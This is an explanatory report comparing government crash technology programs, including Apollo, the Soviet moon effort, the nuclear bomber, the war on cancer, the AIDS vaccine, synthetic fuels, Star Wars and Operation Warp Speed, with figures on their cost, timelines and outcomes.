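On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad in Florida when a fire broke out in their command module. They died within minutes. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, and Seamans wrote that the rising pressure held it shut with a force of about four tons.

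President Johnson let NASA run its own investigation of the Apollo 1 fire. This invited suspicions of a cover-up, but the review took just over two months, while presidential commissions often took more than a year. NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. The first crewed Apollo flight slipped 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968. The fire delayed the landing by less than that, because neither the Saturn V nor the lander would have been ready in 1967. Even so, NASA would probably have missed its deadline for the landing if the schedule had not included spare time.

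People still argue about whether haste caused the deaths of the Apollo 1 crew. The spacecraft had reached Florida with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and technicians made hundreds more there. In 1965 a NASA team had criticized the contractor, North American, for late and poor work, and the investigators found many faults in design and workmanship. Such problems are typical of a program that builds hardware while still designing it. But NASA had used pure oxygen in every Mercury and Gemini flight without a fire, and it did not class the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. A slower program might well have kept the same oxygen and hatch. Haste probably made a spark more likely, but the decisions that made the fire impossible to survive came from years of following a dangerous practice without an accident.

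Three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft failed. The evidence against haste is stronger in this case, because a series of uncrewed tests had gone badly and officials already knew that the spacecraft did not work properly.

### Cost, workforce and share of output

The Planetary Society puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Gemini and the robotic probes bring the total to $28 billion. NASA's own figure of $19.4 billion for Apollo probably leaves out most facilities, salaries and overhead. The estimate given to Eisenhower's cabinet was therefore about right, whereas the atomic bomb had cost at least 15 times its 1941 estimate. Apollo's planners could base their figures on working rockets, but nobody in 1941 had separated uranium on an industrial scale.

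Estimates of the program's share of the American economy differ because some count only Apollo and others count all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives 0.4% of output for Apollo alone in the peak year, 1966. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give 0.8% for all of NASA. Both figures fit an economy of about $780 billion, in which Apollo received $3.0 billion and NASA spent $5.9 billion. Apollo's peak share was about the same as the Manhattan Project's, but Apollo lasted much longer.

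NASA and its contractors employed about 41,000 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak. Around 90% of them worked for companies. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the decade, considered Congress as well as engineering when he placed contracts and new centers. The new center for astronauts went to Houston, home of the congressman whose subcommittee controlled NASA's budget.

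Even Apollo did not get all the money its managers wanted. In 1962 the head of human spaceflight, Brainerd Holmes, said the program was falling behind and asked for extra money, either from Congress or from NASA's other projects. Webb refused both requests, and Kennedy supported him. That November Kennedy asked Webb whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was not. Holmes left the following year. Still, funding peaked three years before the landing, when engineers had the hardest problems to solve, and The Planetary Society credits this early money with keeping the program close to its schedule.

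### The Soviet moon program

The Soviet government did not approve a moon landing program until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. American officials could not know during those years that the Soviets had not yet approved one. In 1963 Kennedy proposed that the two countries cooperate in space. The proposal led to no cooperation, but critics in Congress used it as a reason to cut NASA's budget.

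Sergei Korolev, who had built the rocket that launched Sputnik, led the Soviet effort to land on the Moon. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, wanted to use toxic fuels that could be stored at room temperature. Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen, and the two men stopped working together. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, won a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon on a different rocket. NASA's contractors worked to one plan after competing for contracts, but the Soviet designers kept competing for money and government support. Their projects together had much less money than Apollo.

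Kuznetsov's engines were small, so the bottom stage of Korolev's moon rocket, the N1, needed 30 of them, while the Saturn V's bottom stage had five engines. If each engine works 99% of the time, all five work 95% of the time (0.99⁵), but all 30 work only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). The N1 could keep flying after losing a few engines, as long as a failing engine did not damage its neighbors or upset the controls. Each engine could be fired only once, so engineers tested a sample from each batch and flew the others untested.

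To save time and money, the Soviet program did not build a stand for firing the complete bottom stage of its N1 moon rocket. NASA had fired all of the Saturn V's stages on the ground before the first launch, which is a large part of why all-up testing, or flying all the stages together from the first launch, worked. The N1's designers also used all-up testing, but their launches were the first full tests of the bottom stage. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before that stage finished its burn. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad on July 3, 1969, less than three weeks before the American landing.

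The Soviet lunar program lost its most effective leader when Korolev died in January 1966. The government stopped work on the N1 rocket in 1974 and for years denied that it had tried to land anyone on the Moon. Seamans reproduces a photograph that a visiting MIT professor took of the Soviet lander at a Moscow institute in November 1989.

### Did the spending make the economy more productive?

Supporters of large research programs often cite Apollo as proof that such programs pay for themselves through new technology. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) tested this claim for American manufacturing. Simply comparing places with and without NASA contracts would be misleading, because NASA gave contracts to places with strong industries, which might have grown anyway.

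The economists Kantor and Whalley therefore searched American patents from before 1958 for scientific terms similar to those in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program. This identified the counties and industries that had happened to specialize in useful technology before anyone knew there would be a space race. The sample in their 2023 draft covers 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

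They then combined three comparisons: between the periods before and after the race began, between places with high and low space capability, and between space industries (transportation equipment and electronics) and others. Suppose that after 1958 the space industries grew by 60% in capable places and 20% elsewhere, while other industries grew by 15% and 10%. The gap between places is 40 percentage points for space industries and 5 for other industries. Those 5 points could reflect a general advantage of the capable places, so subtracting them leaves 35 for the space race.

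Employment, output and capital grew by 35% to 50%, according to Kantor in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the companies grew without becoming much more productive, and the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026) compares this with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending.

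The size of this effect is uncertain. The 2023 draft estimated it at $1.60 per dollar, more than five times the published figure. However, the draft cited higher estimates for other spending and also found no sign of unusual benefits. Comparing counties would miss any benefit that reached all of them equally, such as a better computer chip that helped factories everywhere. The study also leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing. It is good evidence against large local spillovers but weaker evidence against national ones. In Kantor's view, the program combined and sped up existing ideas and did little to create new knowledge.

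### The pace after the race

NASA's spending began to fall before anyone reached the Moon, and by the mid-1970s it had dropped by more than half. In 1970 NASA canceled the last three planned landings. Six crews landed in all, and the last left the Moon in December 1972. NASA stated in its budget proposal the next year that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money.

The United States began Artemis, its current program to return astronauts to the Moon, with a presidential directive in December 2017. It has spent about $6 billion a year on the program, compared with about $42 billion in Apollo's peak year, both in 2025 dollars. Dreier writes that Artemis was funded "like a casual stroll turned into a jog". NASA has about 14,000 employees, down from nearly 35,000 in 1964, after losing roughly a fifth of its staff in 2025.

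No Artemis crew had landed on the Moon by late 2026. The next mission, Artemis III, will test landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and a landing is planned for 2028 (Beckinger, *How NASA's Artemis III Lander Test Will Pave Way for Moon Landings*, 2026). In October NASA had still not set a firm launch date for the test (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). NASA is paying both SpaceX and Blue Origin for landers and will not choose between them until tests show which is better (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026).

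If the 2028 date holds, Artemis will have taken more than ten years to repeat what Apollo did in eight, even though NASA now knows that a landing is possible and how to do it. The comparison is not entirely fair to Artemis, which aims to build a base and is projected to cost about $105 billion up to its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo. Artemis also faces some rivalry, because China plans its own landing by 2030.

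The three dates for a crewed landing are:

| | First demonstration | Start of full-scale program | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April 1961 (Gagarin's flight) | May 1961 | July 1969 |
| Soviet Union | April 1961 (Gagarin's flight) | August 1964 | None |

Gagarin's flight showed only that a person could survive in orbit, so most of what a Moon landing required was demonstrated during the lunar program itself. "Use at scale" hardly applies to Moon landings, since only twelve people have walked on the Moon.

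The space race probably brought the moon landing forward by at least fifteen years, though the estimate depends more on money than on engineering. NASA's long-range plan of 1959 placed a landing some time after 1970, but Eisenhower did not intend to pay for it. His adviser estimated that it would cost $26 billion to $38 billion. At Eisenhower's $1 billion a year, NASA would have needed 26 to 38 years to cover that even if it did nothing else, which puts the landing between 1987 and 1999. Cheaper technology might have brought that forward by a few years. But no country has sent anyone back in more than half a century, so it is also possible that nobody would have landed yet without the race.

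## Crash programs that failed to deliver, 1946–1993

The atomic bomb, and later the moon landing, persuaded many Americans that their government could get almost any technology quickly if it spent enough. From 1946 to 1993, American officials and campaigners promised a nuclear-powered bomber, a cure for cancer, a vaccine against AIDS, synthetic fuel to replace imported oil, and a shield against nuclear missiles. None was delivered on time, and most still have not been delivered.

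### The nuclear-powered bomber

In 1946 American bombers could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling. A plane powered by a nuclear reactor could stay up for days, so in May the Army Air Forces hired a company to study one. By 1961 the Air Force, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission had spent about $1.04 billion on the idea, according to the *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

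The simpler of the two engine designs was a jet engine that heated air with a reactor instead of burning fuel. The air entered through a compressor, passed through the reactor's hot core and rushed out of the back. In the other design, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to the engine.

Shielding was the hardest problem in designing a nuclear-powered aircraft. A reactor gives off neutrons, which light materials such as water stop best, and gamma rays, which need heavy ones such as lead. Each added layer stops roughly the same fraction of what reaches it, so engineers could not thin the shield much without exposing the crew. They could save weight by shrinking the core. If the shield is one meter thick, reducing the core's radius from 75 to 50 centimeters cuts the shield's volume by about a third. But to produce the same power, each liter of the smaller core has to generate 3.4 times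 as much heat, and the materials have to survive higher temperatures. Ellis (1950), in *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft*, called the balance between temperature and weight the most important compromise in the design.

Ellis guessed that the nuclear-powered plane would weigh 350,000 to 450,000 pounds. By 1959 its designers expected at least 600,000, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight*. A later NASA study found no fundamental technical obstacle to subsonic nuclear aircraft, provided they weighed more than a million pounds, twice as much as a loaded B-52.

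Between 1955 and 1957, the Air Force made 47 flights of a converted B-36 bomber carrying a three-megawatt reactor that did not power the plane. Brookings' *Converted B-36 Bomber (NB-36H)* describes a 12-ton crew compartment of lead and rubber, and a reactor left unshielded on its top, bottom and sides to save weight. The reactor ran for 89 of the plane's 215 test hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025). Engineers thought they needed about 60 megawatts just to study the problems of a supersonic bomber's reactor.

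On the ground, General Electric ran a jet engine on reactor heat alone in January 1956. The date of the first nuclear-powered flight, however, kept moving:

| Forecast made | First flight expected | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | 1956 or 1957 | 4–5 |
| September 1955 | Second half of 1960 | 5 |
| April 1957 | Late 1963 or 1964 | About 7 |
| July 1960 | Mid-1965 | 5 |

People at the time gave opposite explanations for the delays. In 1959 the Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, complained that the program had looked for "short cuts to early flight" and had spent very little of its $900 million on a better reactor. Congress's atomic energy committee blamed indecision, and counted seven advisory committees in ten years. GAO also criticized the program's constantly changing goals. The Idaho test site shows both faults. In December 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission ruled out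 test flights from there because a crash could spread radioactive material, but workers finished an $8 million hangar for the plane seven months later. General Electric also built a mock-up of the crew cabin, and dietitians planned a five-day menu for the crew.

York's explanation is stronger. Steadier management might have got a plane into the air, but York thought the reactor and engine then under development could "just barely fly". The bomber's builders ordered engines, airframes and hangars before anyone had a reactor light and hot enough to use. DuPont had also started building at Hanford before the research was finished, but by then Fermi's reactor had shown that the central idea worked.

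The need for a nuclear-powered plane was also disappearing, because ordinary bombers had improved and the Air Force had missiles. Pentagon analysts concluded in 1959 that nuclear planes offered no substantial advantage. President Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, when the first experimental flight would have cost at least another $1 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission used the program's research on shielding and heat-resistant materials in its work on space reactors. The program's researchers at Oak Ridge had also run a reactor on molten fuel for nine days in 1954, and engineers are still developing reactors of that kind.

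### The war on cancer

The war on cancer grew out of a campaign led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker, not a sudden emergency. The campaigners had watched Apollo succeed and wanted the same for medicine. In December 1969 they ran newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer and suggesting 1976, the country's 200th birthday, as the date. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. The National Cancer Act, which he signed that December, set no deadline. It authorized about $1.6 billion over three years, and the National Cancer Institute's annual budget more than tripled by 1977.

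In 1971 nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one, though the campaigners had set their date as if scientists roughly understood the disease. Many researchers suspected viruses, and the institute had a large program to find them, but viruses cause only a minority of human cancers. In 1976 a group in San Francisco showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had originally come from normal cells. Over the following decades, researchers learned that cancer is hundreds of diseases, which arise from different combinations of damaged genes, so a single cure was never a realistic goal.

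By the late 1970s, doctors could cure a few more types of cancer, including most cases of testicular cancer. But in 1991 the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was about 8% higher than in 1971, when the National Cancer Act became law. Smoking caused much of the increase.

The search for cancer viruses did help against AIDS. It had trained scientists to grow and study retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and one of the laboratories that identified HIV was at the National Cancer Institute.

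### The AIDS vaccine forecast

Doctors first described AIDS in 1981. On April 23, 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government scientists had found its probable cause. A French group had isolated the same virus a year earlier. In her statement, which her department's McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, Heckler said she hoped that a blood test would be widely available within about six months and that a vaccine would be "ready for testing in about two years". The government's *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984) said more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing by then.

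The forecast about the blood test was nearly right. Regulators licensed one ten months later, in March 1985. The test only had to detect antibodies to the virus, which laboratories already did for other infections.

The vaccine forecast was not far off either if taken literally, since American researchers began testing a candidate on volunteers in 1987. But the public wanted a vaccine that worked, and no candidate has worked well enough to license. In an interview quoted by National History Day, Heckler later called the two-year figure "totally incorrect" and said it had come from Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had identified the virus.

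Most successful vaccines imitate the immunity that people gain by recovering from a disease, but almost nobody recovers from HIV without treatment. The virus copies its genes into the DNA of immune cells, where it can lie dormant for years. It also mutates so fast that antibodies against one version often don't work against the next, and sugar molecules shield much of its surface from antibodies.

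Heckler's forecast had no crash program behind it. Federal health agencies spent roughly $60 million on all AIDS work in fiscal year 1984. Governments and foundations have since spent well over $10 billion on HIV vaccines, so after the first few years, a lack of money explains little of the delay.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Oil prices jumped after the Arab embargo of 1973–74 and again after Iran's revolution in 1979. In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. Output was to reach the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress planned to provide $88 billion, with just under $20 billion available immediately.

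The basic chemistry was proven, since Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War and South Africa was doing so in 1980. But in *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, the economist Hans Landsberg called the 1987 target wholly unrealistic. It required ten plants of a kind the United States had never built, each of which would produce 50,000 barrels a day, cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and use 7 million tons of coal a year.

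Such plants could make money only when oil was expensive. If a $4 billion plant has to earn 10% of its cost each year, it needs $400 million. At about 18 million barrels a year, that is $22 a barrel before paying for coal or its 4,000 workers. Imported oil cost American refiners about $37 a barrel in 1981 and $14 in 1986. At the 1986 price, the plant could not have covered even its construction costs.

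Companies began to pull out when prices weakened in 1982. Resources' *Synfuels* (1983) counted only two major plants under construction at the start of 1983, with a combined capacity of 32,000 barrels a day, and both had government help that predated the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. That February, the Congressional Research Service (1983) thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. The corporation's first two contracts were for 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2% of the goal, according to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*.

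Companies left because oil prices fell, but the Synthetic Fuels Corporation would have missed its 1987 target anyway. Congress closed it in April 1986. The government never spent most of the $88 billion, partly because the corporation relied on price guarantees, which cost taxpayers nothing until a plant delivered fuel. Loans were riskier, and *Synthetic Fuels* (GAO, 1986) reports that the owners of the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which made gas from coal, defaulted on $1.54 billion in August 1985. The plant worked, though, and ran for decades under a new owner.

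In 1942 the United States had to make synthetic rubber at almost any price because Japan had cut off the supply of natural rubber. Giving up on synthetic fuel in the 1980s was the right decision once oil was cheap again, because the country could buy oil instead.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 nuclear warheads that could reach the United States. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to make such weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that the task might take until the end of the century or longer, according to *They Called It Star Wars* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The program, which critics called Star Wars, was also supposed to enable the government to decide by the early 1990s whether to build defenses against a massive Soviet attack.

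GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) puts the cost of the Strategic Defense Initiative at $30.4 billion through 1993. This included $7.9 billion for sensors, $7.4 billion for interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it, and $5.2 billion for lasers and other beam weapons. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that it would take at least another ten years of research to judge whether beam weapons could work. Stars and Stripes (1992) listed abandoned projects, including a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. That laser and related weapons had cost more than $1.8 billion.

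A defense against thousands of warheads has to be almost perfect. Suppose it has three layers and each stops 80% of the warheads that reach it. The share that gets through is 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is 80 warheads out of 10,000. If the attacker reduces each layer's rate to 60%, the share rises to 0.4³, or 6.4%, which is 640 warheads.

An attacker could use decoys to overwhelm a missile defense. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker who adds one warhead and nine convincing balloons forces the defender to shoot at ten objects. The defender can keep up only if ten more interceptors cost less than one more warhead with its balloons. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, made this comparison official policy in 1985, when he argued that a defense was worth building only if adding to it cost less than overcoming it. *Star Wars*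 (Donohue, 1994) describes a RAND study of this cost ratio, which found it very uncertain whether the defense could win.

Congress gave the Strategic Defense Initiative on average 29% less than it requested, so supporters could fairly complain about funding, but a bigger budget would not have raised the cost of Soviet decoys.

In 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, President George H. W. Bush changed the program's goal to stopping small attacks. Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared the Star Wars era over in May 1993. Spring (1993) objected in *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception* that Aspin was only renaming the program. Spring was right about the spending, because the administration requested $3.8 billion for 1994, the same amount Congress had provided for 1993. Even so, the government had given up Reagan's original goal.

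The work on defending against smaller attacks was more successful. The program developed a new interceptor for the Patriot air defense system, and Ukraine has used that interceptor's successors to shoot down Russian ballistic missiles. GAO expected the research to have produced 97 commercial products by the end of 1993, including software for cooling computer chips.

### Were these verdicts premature?

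Defenders of the war on cancer can point to later improvements in survival and death rates. About half of Americans diagnosed with cancer in the mid-1970s survived for five years, after allowing for other causes of death. The American Cancer Society reported in 2026 that this share had reached 70%. Part of the gain comes from earlier diagnosis. A patient who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if the tumor was found at 64 but not if it was found at 67, even if the earlier diagnosis didn't lengthen the patient's life. Death rates, which don't depend on when cancer is diagnosed, fell by about a third between 1991 and 2023. Much of that decline came from less smoking, but a good part came from better treatment and screening.

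Some of the new treatments grew out of basic research that the cancer act helped pay for. The war on cancer looks like a success as a long-term investment in biology. It still failed as a crash program, because the large gains began about fifteen years after the date the campaigners had set.

Progress against HIV came mostly from drugs. A chemist made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, but it failed. Researchers found in 1985 that it blocked HIV, and American regulators approved it only two years later. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable disease. Drugs can also prevent infection. In a trial of lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV. The United States approved it for prevention in 2025.

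The vaccine forecast was wrong, and there was still no licensed HIV vaccine in late 2026, more than forty years after Heckler's announcement. The best result from a large trial, in Thailand in 2009, was a 31% reduction in infections, and later large trials failed. Early trials published in 2025 showed that a series of vaccines could start the immune system toward making the right kind of antibodies, but they did not test whether the vaccines protected people.

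### Which failures were foreseeable?

More money would not have solved most of these problems. The bomber's engineers faced a physical trade-off between weight and temperature. Cancer and HIV researchers didn't understand the basic biology well enough to list the remaining steps. Synthetic fuel lost its market, and an opponent could counter missile defense cheaply. Earlier programs had failed for other reasons: German officials never paid for a full-scale uranium effort, synthetic penicillin could not compete with penicillin made from mold, and Soviet engineers launched their moon rocket without testing its whole first stage on the ground.

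The three dates show how much each program still had to prove when it began:

| | First demonstration | Start of full-scale program | First use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | January 1956 (engine on the ground) | 1951 | None |
| Cancer cure | Before 1971, for a few rare cancers | December 1971 | None for cancer in general |
| HIV vaccine | None | No single program | None |
| Synthetic fuel | Before 1945, in Germany | June 1980 | None in the United States |
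| Defense against a massive missile attack | July 1962 (one warhead) | 1984 | None |

The nuclear bomber's delays were foreseeable. In 1948 an MIT study for the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that a nuclear plane would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings to the Atom*. In 1952 the Air Force nevertheless planned to fly one within five years. When the program ended, its own estimates were close to those of the 1948 study. It would have been harder to predict in 1948 that missiles would make the plane unnecessary.

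Some scientists also warned against the cancer campaign's timetable. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort in 1971 to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The science journalist Judith Randal immediately doubted the HIV vaccine forecast in a column cited by MIT Technology Review. She had good reason, since nobody had made a vaccine against a human retrovirus. But in 1984 scientists knew too little about HIV to predict that a vaccine would take more than forty years.

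Missile defense was the most predictable failure. The United States had already built one system against long-range missiles, Safeguard, and closed it in the 1970s because it cost too much. Engineers had also known since the 1950s that missiles could carry decoys to confuse defenses.

Congress could have counted the plants required and seen that its 1987 target for synthetic fuel was impossible. But very few people in 1980 expected oil prices to fall by more than half over the next six years.

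## COVID-19 vaccines and Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that spread from China to the rest of the world in early 2020. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on January 11, and US regulators authorized the first vaccine eleven months later. Vaccines usually take ten years or more to develop, and the previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine of 1967.

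The U.S. health and defense departments jointly ran Operation Warp Speed, a crash program for COVID-19 vaccines. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* compares it to the Manhattan Project. The two fastest vaccines came from Moderna, a Massachusetts company that had never sold a product, and from Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
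|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the design of their vaccine | 2 |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| May 15 | President Trump announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| July 27 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | 198 |
| November 20 | Pfizer applies for authorization | 314 |
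| December 11 | Regulators authorize Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
| December 18 | Regulators authorize Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

### What existed in January 2020

The coronavirus enters human cells using a surface protein called the spike. Most COVID-19 vaccines teach the immune system to recognize the spike. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for making a protein to the parts of a cell that build it. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for the spike, and the patient's cells make the protein. Its designers need only the virus's genetic sequence and don't have to grow the virus, which is why Moderna and NIH could finish the design in two days.

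Researchers had spent decades making mRNA vaccines possible. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, trace the main steps. Cells treat mRNA made in a laboratory as a sign of infection and respond with inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania largely prevented this by chemically altering one of the molecule's building blocks. mRNA also breaks down quickly and cannot easily enter a cell on its own. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in Vancouver had developed tiny particles of fat that protect it and carry it inside.

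The spike protein changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best if they recognize the earlier shape. The failure of a 1966 vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which infects infants' lungs, led researchers to study such changes. By 2017, a group that included NIH scientists had found that changing two amino acids in the spike of the coronavirus that causes MERS kept the spike in its earlier shape. The same two changes worked on the spike of the COVID-19 virus.

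The chemical change to mRNA was probably a more important advance than the stabilized spike. AstraZeneca's vaccine used an ordinary spike and still prevented 76% of cases in its American trial, so the stabilized spike helped but was not essential. The German company CureVac used the stabilized spike with unmodified mRNA, and its vaccine prevented only 47% of cases. That vaccine also used a lower dose than Moderna's or Pfizer's and faced newer variants, but the dose was low partly because unmodified mRNA causes more side effects.

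Earlier experience with mRNA also helped BioNTech and Moderna develop vaccines quickly. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared them with a Japanese company that failed to do so and found that BioNTech and Moderna had spent years testing the technology on other diseases.

### Where the companies saved time

A new vaccine normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests its safety in fewer than a hundred people, phase 2 tests for an immune response in up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests thousands to see whether it prevents the disease. Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next, because the later phases cost much more.

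In 2020, vaccine developers overlapped the phases of clinical trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that every company in the program that had reached phase 3 started it before completing phase 1. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 results before moving on, but it took three weeks. At least half the companies started testing their vaccines in people before finishing some of their animal studies. They relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type, or ran animal and human tests at the same time.

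Rushed development may have wasted vaccine. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one that was likely to work but might be larger than necessary. Moderna's first vaccine contained 100 micrograms of mRNA per dose, while Pfizer's contained 30. When factories could not keep up with demand, smaller doses might have protected more people.

Companies saved more time by making their vaccines in large quantities while the trials were still running, despite the risk that the vaccines would fail. For five of the vaccines, the government paid 80% to 100% of the cost of development and early manufacturing. It also promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses. In July 2020, for example, it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine.

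Vaccine materials ran short, and one factory waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other orders, as it had for the atomic bomb, and the Army Corps of Engineers supervised the expansion of factories. Officials also sped up visas for foreign technicians and lent 16 quality-control staff from the Defense Department.

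Finally, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saved time by reviewing results as they arrived. It authorized Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the application and Moderna's after 18 days, whereas a standard review takes about ten months. Emergency authorization also required less safety evidence. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to have been observed for two months after their last dose, compared with six months for a full license.

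A slower trial of the same size would also have missed the rarest of the side effects that some people feared this shorter period would hide. Severe allergic reactions followed about 11 of every million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. In the trial, about 22,000 people received about 44,000 doses, so the expected number of such reactions was only 0.5. Doctors could find them reliably only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

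### Why trials finish sooner in an epidemic

A phase 3 trial can end only when enough volunteers have fallen ill. Suppose 15,000 people receive a vaccine, another 15,000 receive a placebo, and the researchers need 150 cases. If 0.5% of unprotected people fall ill each month, the placebo group produces 75 cases a month. A vaccine that prevents 95% of cases adds about four, for a total of 79. The trial then takes

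150 / 79 = 1.9 months

If only 0.05% fall ill each month, the same trial takes 19 months, or needs 300,000 volunteers to finish as quickly.

In Moderna's trial, 185 of about 15,000 people in the placebo group, or 1.2%, fell ill with COVID-19 over roughly two months. Pfizer's trial had 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

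The Zika epidemic, by contrast, faded in 2017 before vaccine developers could complete such trials. Infecting volunteers on purpose, as malaria researchers did during the Second World War, would have made the COVID-19 trials less dependent on the epidemic, but British scientists did not begin the first experiment of this kind until March 2021.

High infection rates could not remove every delay. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA then wanted two months of observation. Pfizer therefore had to wait almost three months from the day the typical volunteer joined. It applied for authorization less than four months after the trial began, so it could not have applied much sooner.

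### Six candidates of three types

Warp Speed's planners originally wanted eight vaccines, two of each of four types, according to an article by its leaders that Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes. They publicly backed six, of three types:

| Type | Company | Efficacy in its large trial | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | 95% | December 2020 |
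| mRNA | Moderna | 94% | December 2020 |
| Harmless virus carrying the spike gene | Janssen (one dose) | 66% | February 2021 |
| Harmless virus carrying the spike gene | AstraZeneca | 76% | None |
| Spike protein | Novavax | 90% | July 2022 |
| Spike protein | Sanofi and GSK | No result until 2022 | None |

The fourth type was a weakened virus that could still multiply in the body. NHS's *Developing a SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Warp Speed* summarizes a 2020 article that listed one such vaccine among the five leading candidates. Merck stopped developing its vaccines of this type in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses.

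Protein vaccines were the slowest of the three types to develop, although they were the only type already in routine American use, for diseases such as hepatitis B. Sanofi and GSK had to repeat an early trial after a measuring error left too little protein in each dose. Novavax started its American trial five months after Moderna and then struggled with manufacturing. If the planners had backed only the proven method, Americans would have waited at least another six months for a vaccine. The builders of the atomic bomb had a similar surprise with their electromagnetic uranium plant.

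Supporting the slower vaccine candidates was expensive. The government promised up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, $1.6 billion to Novavax and about $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, but none of these vaccines was available to the American public in 2021. Doses were also lost to a manufacturing error in March 2021, when a Baltimore plant that was producing both the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines mixed up their ingredients and ruined about 15 million Janssen doses.

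### Costs and deliveries

By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. That was roughly 0.06% of American output that year, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. Spending then grew as the government bought more doses. Lalani and colleagues count $31.9 billion in American public money for the two mRNA vaccines from 1985 to March 2022. About $29.2 billion of this was spent on buying vaccine, and only $337 million was spent before the pandemic. The purchases covered two billion doses at an average price of just under $15. CEPR's *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible* gives an average of $20.69, which must exclude the cheaper doses that the United States bought for other countries. It puts manufacturing costs at $1 to $3 a dose.

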